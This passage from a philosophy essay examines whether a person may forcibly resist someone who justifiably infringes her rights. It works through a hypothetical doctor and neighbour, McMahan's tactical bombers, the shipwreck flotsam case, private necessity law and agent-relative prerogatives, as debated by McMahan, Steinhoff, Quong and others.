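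McMahan also gives a harder case, which does not depend on a mistake. Guards at the Colosseum tell two Roman prisoners of war that they must fight to the death or the guards will kill them both. No difference between the men gives either a duty to sacrifice himself for the other. They can't both have such a duty, because if both tried to fulfil it, neither would kill the other and the guards would kill them both. Tossing a coin might be ideal, but suppose they cannot communicate, or the emperor will have them both killed at the slightest sign that one of them is losing on purpose.

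McMahan thinks it would be wrong to insist that neither man may kill, since it is better for one to live than for both to die. So each has a lesser-evil justification for trying to kill the other, at least if fighting makes it more likely that one will survive. Each is about to infringe the other's right, and each may resist. McMahan once called this a "symmetrical defense case". It is a case of *moral symmetry*, in which each of two opponents may use force against the other.

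One could object that the gladiators merely have an excuse, since they act under a terrible threat. But this implies that it would be morally better for them to stand still and let the guards kill them both, which is hard to believe. If McMahan is right about the case, it is a counterexample to the general rule that nobody may use force to resist someone acting permissibly.

Ines's case differs from the gladiators' in important ways. The reason that supports one gladiator, that one survivor is better than none, supports the other equally. In the aerosol case, the corresponding reason supports only the doctor, because 100 people will die if Ines stops him. The losing gladiator would also have died if both men had refused to fight, so the fight leaves him no worse off than mutual refusal would have. But a doctor whose arm is broken in the struggle is worse off than if neither had fought. McMahan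 once thought that the bombers and the villagers were in a symmetrical conflict, but he no longer does. The gladiator case therefore shows that moral symmetry is possible, but it doesn't establish that Ines may resist.

### One piece of flotsam

The gladiators had no peaceful way of settling who should live. Victor Tadros thinks that people who do have one should normally use it. In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), he argues that if two shipwrecked people find flotsam that can carry only one of them, they should toss a coin for it rather than fight, because a rule that let them fight would favour the strong, and the weak would have reason to object. He also denies that innocent bystanders may shoot down a justified bomber who is about to kill them. Steinhoff (2014) sets out and rejects these arguments in *Why We Shouldn't Reject Conflicts*.

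Steinhoff replies that there is no fixed group of "the strong". Someone who wins fist fights may lose gunfights, and a good wrestler may be helpless in the water, so a rule that permits fighting does not clearly favour anyone in advance. He adds that favouring a person need not be unjust. Tadros himself accepts that if a hungry bear is chasing two people and will eat whichever it catches first, the faster one may outrun the slower. Steinhoff offers a similar case of two fathers, each drowning with his child at night. A coast guard ship can reach only one family and will go to whichever father shouts louder. One father is a famous tenor, and surely he may use his voice, even though the other family will drown as a result.

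These examples show more clearly that people may use superior abilities to save themselves than that they may use force, since the runner and the tenor never touch anyone. Steinhoff also addresses force directly. If the two swimmers are in the same position, then either both attack when they struggle for the flotsam or neither does. If both attack, it is mysterious why each may not defend himself against the other. If neither does, they are merely competing, and competition can be permissible even when it harms the loser. A defender of Tadros could answer that both are attacking and that both should stop and toss a coin. Steinhoff doubts this is realistic, because neither swimmer has reason to trust the other to honour the result. T. M. Scanlon, on whose moral theory Tadros partly relies, tentatively supports letting two people struggle for a single life jacket for much the same reason.

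Even if Steinhoff is right about the flotsam, it doesn't follow that Ines may resist. A coin toss seems fair between the swimmers because they have equally much to lose, but few people would think it fair to toss a coin to decide between one woman's convictions and 100 lives. An impartial procedure would probably let the doctor go ahead, and Ines would still have to explain why she may oppose that result.

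Tadros also raises a challenge that applies more directly to Ines. He asks how your interest in staying alive can be strong enough to make it permissible for you to stop me from killing you if it is too weak to make the killing wrong. Ines would face the same question about her convictions. Steinhoff answers with a principle that Tadros accepts, that people are not normally morally required to adopt strangers' goals as their own at great personal sacrifice. A bomber who kills a bystander as a side effect does not require her to adopt his goals, but Steinhoff argues that a rule against fighting back does, because she would have to give up her life for the people he is rescuing.

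In one of Steinhoff's examples, a bear is chasing a stranger, and your father can save the stranger by setting off an explosion that will crush your arm. Your father doesn't know you are there, and he won't set it off if he sees you. Steinhoff thinks you may wave to him, because standing still would mean sacrificing your arm to the stranger's goal of surviving. If he is right, you may thwart a rescue to avoid a loss well short of death, which is encouraging for Ines. But his example involves one stranger rather than her 100 patients, and waving injures nobody. The number of people might well matter. Tadros says that a person must give up her life if that is the only way to save a million others, and Steinhoff takes this to suggest that ten would not be enough, which leaves the case of 100 open.

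Steinhoff's answer also seems to work better for the vent case than for the broken arm case. If Ines must leave the vent open, it can only be for the patients' sake, so she must bear a grave loss for their benefit. But she might have to leave the doctor's arm alone because it is his. Forbidding someone to push a bystander off a bridge does not make her adopt the bystander's goals, even if the push would save her life. Steinhoff would reply that the doctor is a threat, not a bystander, and that people may aim to harm those who threaten them. That is true of an ordinary attacker, but whether it is true of a justified one is the point in dispute. Since moral symmetry is possible, the doctor's justification does not by itself forbid Ines to use force. But she needs a further argument to show that she may injure him, either that he has lost his right not to be injured or that she may act despite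 that right.

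## Does a justified interferer lose the right not to be harmed?

If the doctor has lost his right not to be injured, breaking his arm would wrong him no more than using the grenade wrongs the jealous attacker, and Ines would have to answer only for what happens to the patients. Philosophers have debated whether people like him are liable in this way mostly by discussing the wartime bomber cases on which Ines's case is modelled.

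### The tactical bombers

In McMahan's version, a crew of five is fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. Enemy soldiers will kill 100 innocent civilians unless the crew bombs a target on the border. The explosion will hurl debris into a neutral country and kill the five residents of a tiny village. Their deaths are a side effect that does nothing to help the mission. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon and can shoot down the plane before it drops the bomb.

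McMahan chooses the details to remove distractions. The civilians are strangers to the crew. The villagers are recluses with no special ties to one another, so none of them has more reason to kill for a neighbour than for herself. Everyone involved knows the facts. There are as many bombers as villagers, so neither group can say that more of its members would die.

The raid saves 20 people for each person it kills, whereas the engineer who turns the trolley saves only five. McMahan admits that this comparison isn't conclusive, because the engineer redirects an existing threat and the bombers create a new one. But he doubts that this difference outweighs the raid's better ratio. He therefore treats the bombing as justified and leaves open whether it is also required.

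Most people with whom McMahan has discussed the case think the villagers may shoot, but it is harder to say why. The bombers don't deserve to die, and they haven't consented to an attack. Killing them can't be the lesser evil either, since the villagers would intentionally kill as many people as they saved and leave the 100 civilians to die. McMahan sees two remaining possibilities. The bombers may be liable, or the villagers may have an agent-relative permission, one that belongs to them alone, to kill people who are not liable.

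### The case for liability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Uwe Steinhoff, Adam Hosein, David Rodin and Kaila Draper among those who think justified threateners are liable. On their view, threatening someone with harm to which they are not liable is enough to make a person liable. The bombers may drop the bomb because they have good reasons to, but the villagers have the same right to their lives as they would have against a murderer, and the bombers are about to act against that right.

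Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, explains why this makes only the bombers liable. He compares them with a man who has been pushed down a well and will crush the person at the bottom. Because the man can't stop his fall, Steinhoff thinks that both people lose their claims against each other and that each may fight. The bombers, by contrast, can turn the plane round, and they, not the villagers, are forcing a choice between their lives and the villagers' lives. The doctor can similarly leave the valve closed, but only by letting 100 people die, which makes it less obvious that the choice should count against him.

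In his 2014 chapter on justified aggressors, Hosein reaches a more limited conclusion. As Kimberly Ferzan reports in a review for the law journal Jotwell, he holds that people become liable when they are going to violate *or* infringe a right. He also defends a "principle of just beneficence", which requires a rescuer who distributes harm to do it in the way that best fits what justice requires. The principle rests on the idea that people should bear the burdens of their own good deeds and not shift them onto others. Yet Hosein does not think the villagers may stop the raid by shooting down the plane. This is only because the civilians need the raid to succeed, since the bombers' own rights do not rule it out. Once the bomb has fallen, the villagers may use a shield that deflects the debris into the plane.

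Suppose the doctor could send the aerosol through his own office instead of Ines's flat, so that he would lose his convictions and she would keep hers. Hosein's principle seems to require this, and many people would agree that a doctor who chose her flat had treated her unjustly. But Ferzan suspects that when a rescuer doesn't choose the least harmful way of doing good, his act may not be justified. If she is right, the doctor who chose Ines's flat would be liable because he lacked a justification, and we could learn nothing from the case about justified interferers. In the original case he has no other route, so if he is liable, it can only be because he infringes her right.

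Much of the interest in this question comes from the ethics of war. Steinhoff (2012), in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observes that in almost all modern wars, soldiers on the justified side violate the rights of innocent people. If that makes them liable to attack, they may be as liable as the soldiers they are fighting. McMahan has long denied that the two sides are equally liable, so he has much at stake in denying that the bombers are liable.

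### Why a justification might protect the bombers

In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan (2008) sums up his position as "justification defeats liability". In his view, someone who acts permissibly but without a positive justification can still be liable. A careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian after a mechanical failure is liable because, although she was permitted to drive, she chose to impose a small risk on other people and was unlucky. An ambulance driver taking a critically ill patient to hospital would be exempt, because she is justified in driving and not merely permitted to.

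McMahan treats self-defence as a way of distributing harm that somebody must suffer. When a murderer attacks, it is more just to harm him than to let his victim die. But McMahan sees no reason of justice to direct harm towards people who are acting out of respect for morality. He writes that "justice is silent" between them and an innocent bystander. Steinhoff would reply that justice does distinguish between the two sides, because the villagers were living quietly at home until the bombers endangered them. They disagree, then, about whether someone who starts a conflict for a good enough reason should still bear the harm it causes.

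Jonathan Quong reaches McMahan's conclusion for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people become liable by treating others as though they lacked rights. The jealous attacker does this, but the bombers don't, because their justification is that saving 100 people outweighs the villagers' rights, not that the villagers have none. The doctor could say the same to Ines. David Clark objects that this view would protect too many people. Someone who wrongly believes he has a lesser-evil justification also acknowledges his victim's rights, so he too would escape liability, even if he had badly miscalculated.

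Helen Frowe also denies that justified threateners are liable. Her central claim is that people are typically *required* to act on lesser-evil justifications when they can save others. She infers that if the engineer is morally required to turn the trolley, the workman on the side track may not prevent it. Her claim could also support non-liability, because it seems unfair for someone to lose his protection against injury by doing what he was required to do. But this argument is an inference from her claim, and it depends on a disputed premise, since most philosophers who have considered the question think the engineer may turn the trolley but need not. The argument might still apply to the doctor, who presumably has special duties to his patients.

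McMahan also finds some support in the law. A justification normally defeats criminal liability, and it defeats the standard kind of liability in *tort*, the law of compensation for private wrongs. One practical reason is that it would be foolish to deter conduct the law is meant to encourage. McMahan concedes that this reason hardly applies to soldiers, who expect the enemy to shoot at them anyway. It applies better to rescuers, since a doctor who knew that Ines could injure him without wronging him might hesitate to save the patients. But this is a reason to have a rule that protects him, not direct evidence about his moral rights.

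### Could strangers and enemies shoot too?

McMahan's main objection to liability, which he also makes to extending Thomson's theory, is that strangers could then permissibly shoot down the plane. So could the bombers' own allies, even though they share the mission's aim. Worst of all, so could the enemy soldiers, who created the need for the raid and whose side is about to murder the 100 civilians. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the bombers have no right against being killed by these soldiers.

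One could try to avoid this problem by saying that the bombers lose their right only against certain people. Liability can be limited in this way, as when a criminal is liable to punishment by a court but not by his neighbours. But the results would be plausible only if the bombers lost their right against the villagers, the villagers' families and disinterested strangers, and kept it against their own allies and the enemy. McMahan thinks such a list would be ad hoc.

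*The Liability of Justified Attackers* (Steinhoff 2016) gives a better answer by distinguishing liability from permission. A 500-year-old oak has no right against being cut down, but that doesn't justify cutting it down. Likewise, a stranger who shot the bombers would not wrong them, but he would still need a reason good enough to let 100 civilians die, and he has none. In another of Steinhoff's cases, Karl is about to slap you out of spite, and if you defend yourself, his dictator father will kill 100 innocent people. Karl could not complain if you hit him, but you ought not to do it. Hosein's view gives a similar answer, since he thinks concern for the civilians is what forbids shooting down the plane.

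McMahan tries to test this answer by supposing that the enemy soldiers have a change of heart and can make sure the civilians live whatever happens to the plane, but can't communicate with the bombers. He thinks it would still be wrong for the soldiers to kill the bombers to save the villagers, which suggests that the bombers have kept their rights. Steinhoff replies that if the civilians are already safe, the raid is unnecessary and therefore unjustified. This seems correct, at least if justification depends on the facts and not just on what the bombers have reason to believe.

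A case set slightly later avoids the difficulty. Suppose the bomb has hit its target and the 100 civilians are safe, but the debris is still in the air. A stranger can stop it only with an explosion that will also destroy the plane. The raid was necessary, and nothing the stranger does can undo the good it achieved. If the bombers have no right not to be killed, the stranger would be saving five people who have that right by killing five who don't, and it is hard to see what would forbid this. Steinhoff's point about the oak tree doesn't help much here, because saving five lives is an excellent reason. Anyone who thinks the stranger must hold back therefore has some reason to believe that the bombers are not liable. People who accept Hosein's shield may not share that intuition, so the case counts against the liability view but doesn't refute it.

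### May the bombers fight back?

If the bombers are liable, they have no more right to fight back than the jealous attacker, even when the villagers are aiming at them. McMahan finds this hard to accept, because the bombers are risking their lives for strangers while the villagers are only protecting themselves. Even if both groups act with a justification, he says, the only difference between them is that the bombers attacked first, and they were justified in doing so.

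Steinhoff answers that the cases also differ because the bombers are infringing the villagers' rights, whereas people infringe nobody's rights by living in a village. On his view, the bombers may still fire back, because they have to survive to complete the raid, and the raid is the lesser evil. McMahan grants that they may fire back for this reason, but he does not regard this as a right of self-defence. The distinction matters because a permission based on the mission ends when the mission does. The doctor, for instance, could protect his arm while he needed it to open the valve. If a colleague took over, the doctor would need another reason for resisting a blow.

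Steinhoff then turns the objection against McMahan. McMahan thinks the bombers have kept their right to defend themselves, which seems to imply that the villagers have lost theirs. But the villagers have done nothing to lose it. McMahan insists that the villagers still have their right to life, and Steinhoff asks why the bombers' justification should take away the villagers' right to defend themselves but not their right to life.

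Steinhoff adds a case in which 500 other villagers come to defend the five, each with an anti-aircraft gun, and the bombers can reach their target only by killing all 500. On McMahan's view, the 500 would be liable because they would be threatening people who are not liable. McMahan also holds that there is no limit to the number of liable people one may kill, so the bombers could kill 505 people to save 100. Steinhoff finds this morally unacceptable.

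McMahan's defenders could reply that the villagers' right of self-defence never included a right to kill people who are not liable, so the villagers forfeit nothing. Someone running from a murderer may not push a bystander off a bridge to escape, and nobody says that she has lost her right to life. Steinhoff would call this restriction arbitrary unless there is an independent argument that the bombers are not liable. Even with such an argument, the deaths of the 500 would be no easier to accept. It might be more plausible to say that people who defend their neighbours in such circumstances have a strong excuse, which reduces the harm to which they are liable.

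### Does owing compensation make someone liable?

The villagers' surviving relatives could reasonably ask the bombers for compensation. If the villagers shot the plane down instead, Steinhoff thinks the bombers' relatives couldn't reasonably ask the villagers for any. He takes this difference as a sign that the bombers wrong the villagers and not the other way round. On this view, if justified agents must pay for the damage they do, their justification can't have cancelled their liability, and they may be liable to defensive force too.

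McMahan tests this argument on a smaller emergency. A passer-by finds a man in a diabetic coma who will die within minutes unless he gets insulin. The owner of the house across the street has plenty of insulin but isn't home. The passer-by breaks in, takes a dose and saves the man. Tort law requires her to compensate the owner for the damage and the insulin, and many people think she also has a moral duty to do so.

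McMahan replies that even if the passer-by must pay for the insulin she takes, this doesn't make her liable to force. If the owner had been at home and unwilling to part with it, he would not have been permitted to injure her to keep it. Steinhoff agrees about the owner, but for a different reason. He imagines that the house contains two equally effective doses, and that the passer-by takes the much more expensive one out of spite. Taking that dose is unjustified, but if there is no time to exchange it, the owner still may not stop her, because the diabetic would die. So the owner's duty to hold back depends on the life at stake, and we can't infer from it whether a justification protects the person who has one.

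McMahan also considers a version in which the loss would be so great that the owner would have no duty to give up the insulin. He thinks the owner could then prevent the rescue, but not by seriously harming the passer-by. Steinhoff points out that killing or maiming her to protect property would be disproportionate anyway. It is much less clear that she would be immune to a push or a punch to the solar plexus. This matters for Ines, who is not defending property and may only need to break an arm.

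McMahan's bolder reply is that the passer-by owes nothing. The owner would have had to give up the insulin if he had been at home, so she carried out his duty for him. McMahan thinks a public fund should ideally cover such losses and that, without one, the diabetic should pay because he benefited. Steinhoff objects that a duty to hand something over doesn't cancel the other person's duty to pay. A baker who has agreed to sell you a cheesecake must give it to you, and you still owe him the price. If the passer-by is too poor to pay, she should at least apologise, which suggests that she does owe the owner something. *Compensating beneficiaries*, a paper on military intervention, takes a middle position, arguing that people harmed to prevent a greater evil can have a claim to compensation even if the interveners are not the ones who must pay it.

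McMahan's remark about the diabetic seriously weakens the argument from compensation, whoever is right about the passer-by. The diabetic was unconscious and did nothing that could make him liable to anything, yet he may have a duty to pay compensation. Similarly, suppose that in the aerosol case one of the cured patients, and not the doctor, had the only dose of Ines's antidote. He would surely owe it to her, since the release that saved his life harmed her. But he lay in bed during the release, and nobody would conclude that she would have been permitted to break *his* arm. Such debts show that Ines has lost something she had a right to, but not that the person who owes the debt has lost a right.

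In a familiar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authorities who demolish houses to make way for a new road owe the homeowners compensation, but the homeowners may not stop the bulldozers by force. Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker, which McMahan also uses, suggests that this does not depend on the authority of the state, which the doctor lacks if he is acting on his own judgement. Caught in a snowstorm, the hiker breaks into an empty cabin and burns some of the furniture to keep from freezing. He should pay for the furniture, but the owner would have had no right to use force to keep him out.

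### Docks in a storm

Courts have dealt with real cases like the hiker's under the doctrine of *private necessity*, which concerns people who use someone else's property to escape an emergency. In the American case of Ploof v. Putnam (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private dock. According to their complaint, the dock owner's servant untied the sloop, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity could justify the mooring, and that the owner could be liable for his servant's resistance to it.

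Two years later, in Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co., the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a steamship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm. The crew replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but held that the ship's owners had to pay for the damage, because they had saved their ship at the dock owner's expense.

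Section 904 of the German Civil Code combines these results in a single rule. An owner may not forbid interference with his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage to the owner, but he can demand compensation. The section doesn't specify who must pay, and German lawyers have disagreed about whether it should be the person who interfered or the person who benefited.

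The two dock cases and the German rule make it hard to argue that someone loses protection against force just because he owes compensation. In all three, a person acting from necessity may use another's property, and the owner must put up with it even though someone may have to pay him afterwards. But legislators and judges choose rules partly for convenience, and these rules concern property, so they don't show that somebody whose life is in danger must put up with a justified attack.

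Steinhoff thinks property differs in kind from life and limb. He cites German legal doctrine, which denies a necessity justification for killing or maiming innocent people because nobody can reasonably expect them to sacrifice their lives or bodies for strangers. He thinks such killings can be justified when enough is at stake, but he accepts the reason behind the doctrine and concludes from it, much as he does against Tadros, that we can't reasonably expect the victims not to fight back. He believes American states that follow the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code, take much the same position.

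Steinhoff's argument explains well why the villagers differ from a dock owner, but it is less successful in showing that the bombers have lost a right. The villagers would have to give up so much that we can't expect them to submit. This could mean that they have a special permission to fight, or that we should excuse them if they do, but in either case shooting the bombers could still wrong them. Steinhoff thinks liability is the only explanation left because he rejects the idea of a permission to override the rights of people who aren't liable. His case therefore depends on whether he is right to reject it.

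### Is the doctor liable?

None of these writers discusses a threatened change of values, so we have to infer what their views imply about the doctor. Steinhoff's answer would depend largely on whether losing one's convictions is more like losing life or limb or more like losing property. Ines's convictions are obviously not property, and if losing them is about as serious as losing one's eyes or legs, the reason behind his threshold seems to apply, since we can no more expect her to give up her conscience for strangers than to give up her sight. On Steinhoff's view, the doctor would then probably be liable to a broken arm, which is a smaller injury than the one he is about to inflict. Ines would still need a justification for stopping the rescue, because the doctor's liability alone doesn't provide one.

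On Hosein's view the doctor would also be liable, but it would be wrong for Ines to break his arm to stop the release, because the patients would die. Once they were safe, if some of the aerosol were still drifting towards her flat, it might be permissible for her to switch on a fan that blew it back into the doctor's office, even though he would then lose his own convictions.

If McMahan, Quong or Frowe is right, the doctor keeps his right not to be injured. But McMahan allows exceptions. If the doctor had wrongfully caused the infection, that might make him liable even though releasing the aerosol is now justified. A professional duty to bear the burdens of his own work could also make him liable. Doctors accept some risk of catching their patients' diseases, but their duties are unlikely to include giving up their deepest convictions so that a neighbour can keep hers. In any case, the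 doctor in the example could not have taken the loss on himself.

The antidote case suggested that Ines keeps her right, and a similar example suggests the same about the doctor. Suppose Ines breaks his arm, but a colleague releases the aerosol anyway and the patients recover. If the doctor was liable, Ines owes him nothing and he has no complaint, even though he was hurt while doing what he had good moral reason to do. It seems more plausible that she owes him at least an apology, however well we understand why she did it. Steinhoff would probably disagree, given what he says about the bombers. But the argument from compensation does not establish liability, and liability would leave the bombers open to attack by strangers even after the civilians are safe. On balance, the doctor probably keeps his right not to be injured. If so, Ines may break his arm only if she has a justification for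 infringing that right.

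## May the target harm a justified interferer who has kept that right?

If the doctor has kept his right not to be injured, Ines needs a justification for breaking his arm. She can't call it the lesser evil while the rescue depends on him, because 100 people would die if she stopped him. The remaining possibility is that she may give her own losses more weight than a stranger would have to, and that this extra weight sometimes justifies harming someone who is not liable to harm.

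Philosophers call this an *agent-relative permission* or *prerogative*. Ines would have it because the loss would be hers, so a passer-by who understood the situation equally well would not have it.

### Giving one's own life extra weight

Most people already accept something like this about rescue. You need not give up your legs to save a stranger's life, even though an impartial observer would think a life matters more than a pair of legs. Philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler used prerogatives to explain why people may refuse such costly help. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics such as Shelly Kagan asked why people may give their own interests extra weight only in these cases. If your legs count for more when you decide whether to save me, they should also count for more when you decide whether to harm me. Harming me may be harder to justify than leaving me to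 die, but that only means you need a better reason. The critics meant this as an objection to prerogatives, but several theorists of self-defence, including Jonathan Quong, have accepted the conclusion.

A permission of this kind would fit the earlier judgement that Ines owes the doctor at least an apology for his broken arm, since she would still have infringed his right. Strangers could not act on her permission, so it avoids the liability view's problem with strangers who shoot at the bombers. The doctor would also be permitted to protect his arm for his own sake, even after a colleague had taken over the valve and the patients no longer needed him.

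### McMahan's change of mind

In 2005 McMahan argued that the villagers had an agent-relative permission to fight off even a justified infringement of their rights, provided that morality did not require them to give up their lives for the bombers' goal. He also assumed that this permission gave them a justification, and that a justification protects people from liability. Neither side would then be liable, and each could attack the other in self-defence.

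This fits what most people say about the villagers, and perhaps what they say about a real war. Before the Nazi invasion, the Soviet Union wanted a piece of Finnish territory to defend Leningrad better. It offered the Finns a larger area in exchange and went to war when they refused. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of the city. McMahan asks us to suppose that the Finns were entitled to refuse and that the Soviets nevertheless had a lesser-evil justification for attacking. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting back. But the admirers may have thought the Soviet attack was unjustified, in which case their admiration is little evidence about resisting justified threats.

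By 2014 McMahan distrusted his intuition about the villagers. He now thinks the balance of reasons is against letting them kill the bombers, though he does not claim that his arguments are decisive. His main worry dates from 1994, before he held the view he gave up. He considered an agent-relative permission to kill people who threaten others through no fault of their own, but rejected it because it seemed to allow killing innocent bystanders too.

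### May I do the same for someone I love?

Thomson thinks there is no such permission. A person starving in a dungeon may not eat a baby to stay alive, so trying to save herself can't be enough to justify killing. Thomson asks what reason there could be to limit the permission to killing people who will otherwise kill you. If what matters is that I am the one in danger, that is just as true when I am starving as when a man is driving a truck at me.

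Thomson's most important objection is that if a person may do something to save her own life, she may surely do the same for anyone she loves. But if the permission extends that far, a man whom nobody loves will have fewer people who may defend him than a well-loved man in the same danger, which Thomson finds unacceptable. She suspects that people who believe in the permission have noticed only that wrongdoing is easier to excuse when people do it to save themselves.

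McMahan's chapter offers an answer, although he no longer accepts the view it would protect. A mother who defends her son may have a permission of her own, which McMahan calls *associative*. It comes from being his mother, whereas the son's permission comes from his relation to himself. McMahan even allows that a parent might be permitted to defend a child who had no permission to defend herself.

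This explains how I could be allowed to defend someone I love without everyone else being allowed to. It also makes the case of the bore less of a problem, since we already think a father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, which also leaves an unloved man worse off. But the father doesn't attack anybody, so Thomson could still say that love is too weak a reason to kill someone who has a right to live.

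### Removing people and using them

Quong's defence of the permission starts from people who threaten others without doing anything, such as a woman falling down a well who will crush you unless you destroy her with a ray gun. In the interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (Public Ethics Radio, 2012), he argues that an unconscious falling person can no more violate your rights than a falling boulder can, so she has not forfeited any rights. He thinks you may still destroy her, because morality has to leave people some room to value their own lives beyond their impersonal worth. He continues to defend this prerogative in *The morality of defensive force* (2020).

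Without some limit, the permission would also allow you to grab a bystander and use her as a shield. Quong rules this out with a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A killing is *eliminative* if it removes someone who is in your way or endangering you, and you would have been safe had she never been there. It is *opportunistic* if you need the person you kill, or something that belongs to her, to save yourself. Killing the falling woman is eliminative, and using the bystander as a shield is opportunistic. Quong thinks that using people is much worse than removing them, and that the permission does not extend to using them.

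*The Morality of Defensive Force* turns this into a test, which the commentary *The Scope of the Means Principle* quotes. If the act could not succeed with the victim and her rightful property absent, it uses her, whatever the agent intends.

In 2016 Quong applied the permission to the engineer who is about to turn the trolley away from five people and onto the workman. Suppose the workman has a grenade that would destroy the switch and kill the engineer. Quong denies that the engineer is liable, but killing the engineer doesn't use him, because the workman would be safe if the engineer were not there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong holds that the workman may kill the engineer, at least when this does not prevent the rescue of the five. Helen Frowe rejects even this limited permission. Quong's qualification matters to Ines because breaking the doctor's arm before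 the release prevents the rescue.

Quong also argues from an example of Thomson's. Some music lovers have connected your circulatory system to that of an unconscious violinist with a kidney disease, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Almost everyone thinks you may unplug yourself. The violinist has done nothing to forfeit a right, so Quong takes this to support a permission to let serious harm come to people who are not liable. The example looks promising for Ines because you would be letting the violinist die to avoid only nine months of inconvenience.

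Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that a person can lack a right without ever having forfeited it. The important question is whether the violinist has a right to stay connected, and Steinhoff thinks he plainly doesn't. No Western legal system would let his dependants sue you for wrongful death, yet Quong thinks that people who infringe rights owe compensation. This seems a good objection. The violinist would need a right to use your body, whereas the doctor claims a right only to his own arm. We can therefore infer little from your freedom to unplug yourself about whether Ines may injure the doctor.

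### The bystander on the bridge

A second case of Thomson's poses a bigger problem for Quong. A killer is chasing you, and you can escape only by crossing a narrow, wobbly public bridge. A woman is sitting in the middle, enjoying the view. If you run onto the bridge, it will shake and she will fall to her death. In McMahan's version, you have to shake the bridge on purpose to get her off it. Few people believe you may do either.

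But you wouldn't be using her in either version, because you would escape more easily if she weren't there. If you run across, her death is a side effect. If you shake the bridge, it is an eliminative killing, like the killing of the bombers. McMahan concludes that a permission strong enough to let the villagers shoot would also let you clear the bridge.

Quong replies that a bridge too weak for two people is in effect a space for one, and that the woman has a prior claim to it because she was there first. By running onto the bridge you seize something that is hers, which he counts as using her. McMahan agrees that one can use a person by using her property. If two people need the same medicine to survive and one of them owns it, the other uses her by taking it for himself. But he doesn't think sitting on a public bridge gives anyone a comparable claim to it. He adds that shaking her off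 would be wrong even if you owned the bridge. This is hard to answer, because if the wrong lay in taking the woman's space, it should disappear when the space is yours.

*The Scope of the Means Principle* raises a more general doubt about Quong's method of first working out what people have a right to and only then asking whether someone has used them. In one of its cases, Billy is sliding across an icy pavement into the path of a trolley that is about to paralyse five people. His body would slow it enough to save them, though he would be paralysed himself. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide so that the five will be saved. She seems to use Billy wrongfully. Yet if she had to choose between rescuing him and rescuing five others from a separate danger, he would have no right to be chosen. So it is difficult to explain the wrong by a right he already had. If using a person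 does not always depend on prior rights, Quong's appeal to the woman's claim over the bridge looks less secure.

A defender of the permission might do better to drop the argument about space and limit the permission to people who are about to infringe your rights. This would exclude the woman on the bridge. It would also give Thomson the reason she asked for, because the permission would depend on someone being about to do what he owes it to you not to do, and not just on your being in danger. But Quong could not then use the permission to explain why you may destroy the falling woman, who on his view threatens no right. McMahan would also ask why a bomber acting for excellent moral reasons should have less protection than a person admiring the view. Someone who answers that the bomber has weakened his own claim against the villagers is close to saying that he is liable to them after all.

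### Six bystanders for five villagers

McMahan's other argument is that if the villagers' extra weight is enough to justify intentionally killing five bombers, it should also be enough to justify killing somewhat more than five bystanders as a side effect. The argument assumes that intended killing is significantly harder to justify than killing as a side effect. If the villagers shoot down the plane, they act against a constraint on harming people who are not liable and another on intending to harm them. Someone who kills bystanders as a side effect acts against only the first.

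Now imagine that the villagers can jam the plane's bomb doors. This would leave the bombers unhurt but kill six innocent bystanders as a side effect. By this reasoning, the villagers may jam the doors, even though more innocent people would die than they would save. Few people would accept this. Many think it wrong to kill even an equal number of bystanders to save oneself.

Quong might resist the step to six bystanders. His test for using people ignores intentions, and Thomson denies that intentions affect permissibility at all. If eliminative killing is no worse than killing as a side effect, a permission to kill five bombers implies at most a permission to kill five bystanders. That is still hard to believe, so questioning the role of intentions weakens McMahan's argument but does not defeat it. Limiting the permission to killing people who are about to infringe one's rights would exclude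 the bystanders altogether, but only if we can explain why the bombers have less protection than the bystanders.

### After the target has been destroyed

Shooting down the plane before the raid has two things against it, because it kills people who have a right to live and it leaves the 100 civilians to die. To separate these reasons, McMahan looks for ways in which the villagers could save themselves at the bombers' expense while the civilians survive. In one variant they can make the plane crash onto the military target, which destroys the target and kills only the crew. In three others the target has already gone and the debris is in the air:

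- They can fly the plane by remote control into the debris and use it as a shield.
- They can set off an explosion that deflects the debris but also destroys the plane.
- They can turn the debris aside, but only so that it hits the plane.

McMahan thinks that if the bombers aren't liable, the villagers may not crash the plane or use it as a shield, because both would save the villagers by using the crew. To test whether they may cause the explosion, he imagines five people trapped on a trolley track who can survive only by setting off a bomb that will derail the trolley and kill five bystanders. He thinks they may not set off the bomb, and that the villagers may not cause the explosion either. The bombers caused the debris, but he considers this irrelevant if their justification kept them from becoming liable.

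He is less certain about turning the debris aside. Redirecting a threat from yourself towards someone else might be morally worse than refusing to make a great sacrifice to save a person, but not as bad as killing her in some other way.

Perhaps the villagers may turn the debris aside because rescuers ought to bear the harm their own rescues cause. In the *Two-Option Bombing* case, the bombers can attack in a way that sends the debris either onto the village or into their own plane, and they have no parachutes. Some people would say that the bombers must take the second option, and that the villagers may therefore send the harm back to them. McMahan compares this with a trolley case. A trolley is heading for five people straight ahead, with a man trapped on the left branch of the track and a woman trapped on the right. The man has the switch. McMahan thinks the man may send the trolley towards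 the woman instead of himself, though he notes that Thomson disagrees. But McMahan also thinks the woman may then send it back if she can, even though it will kill the man. This gives some support to the villagers who turn the debris towards the plane.

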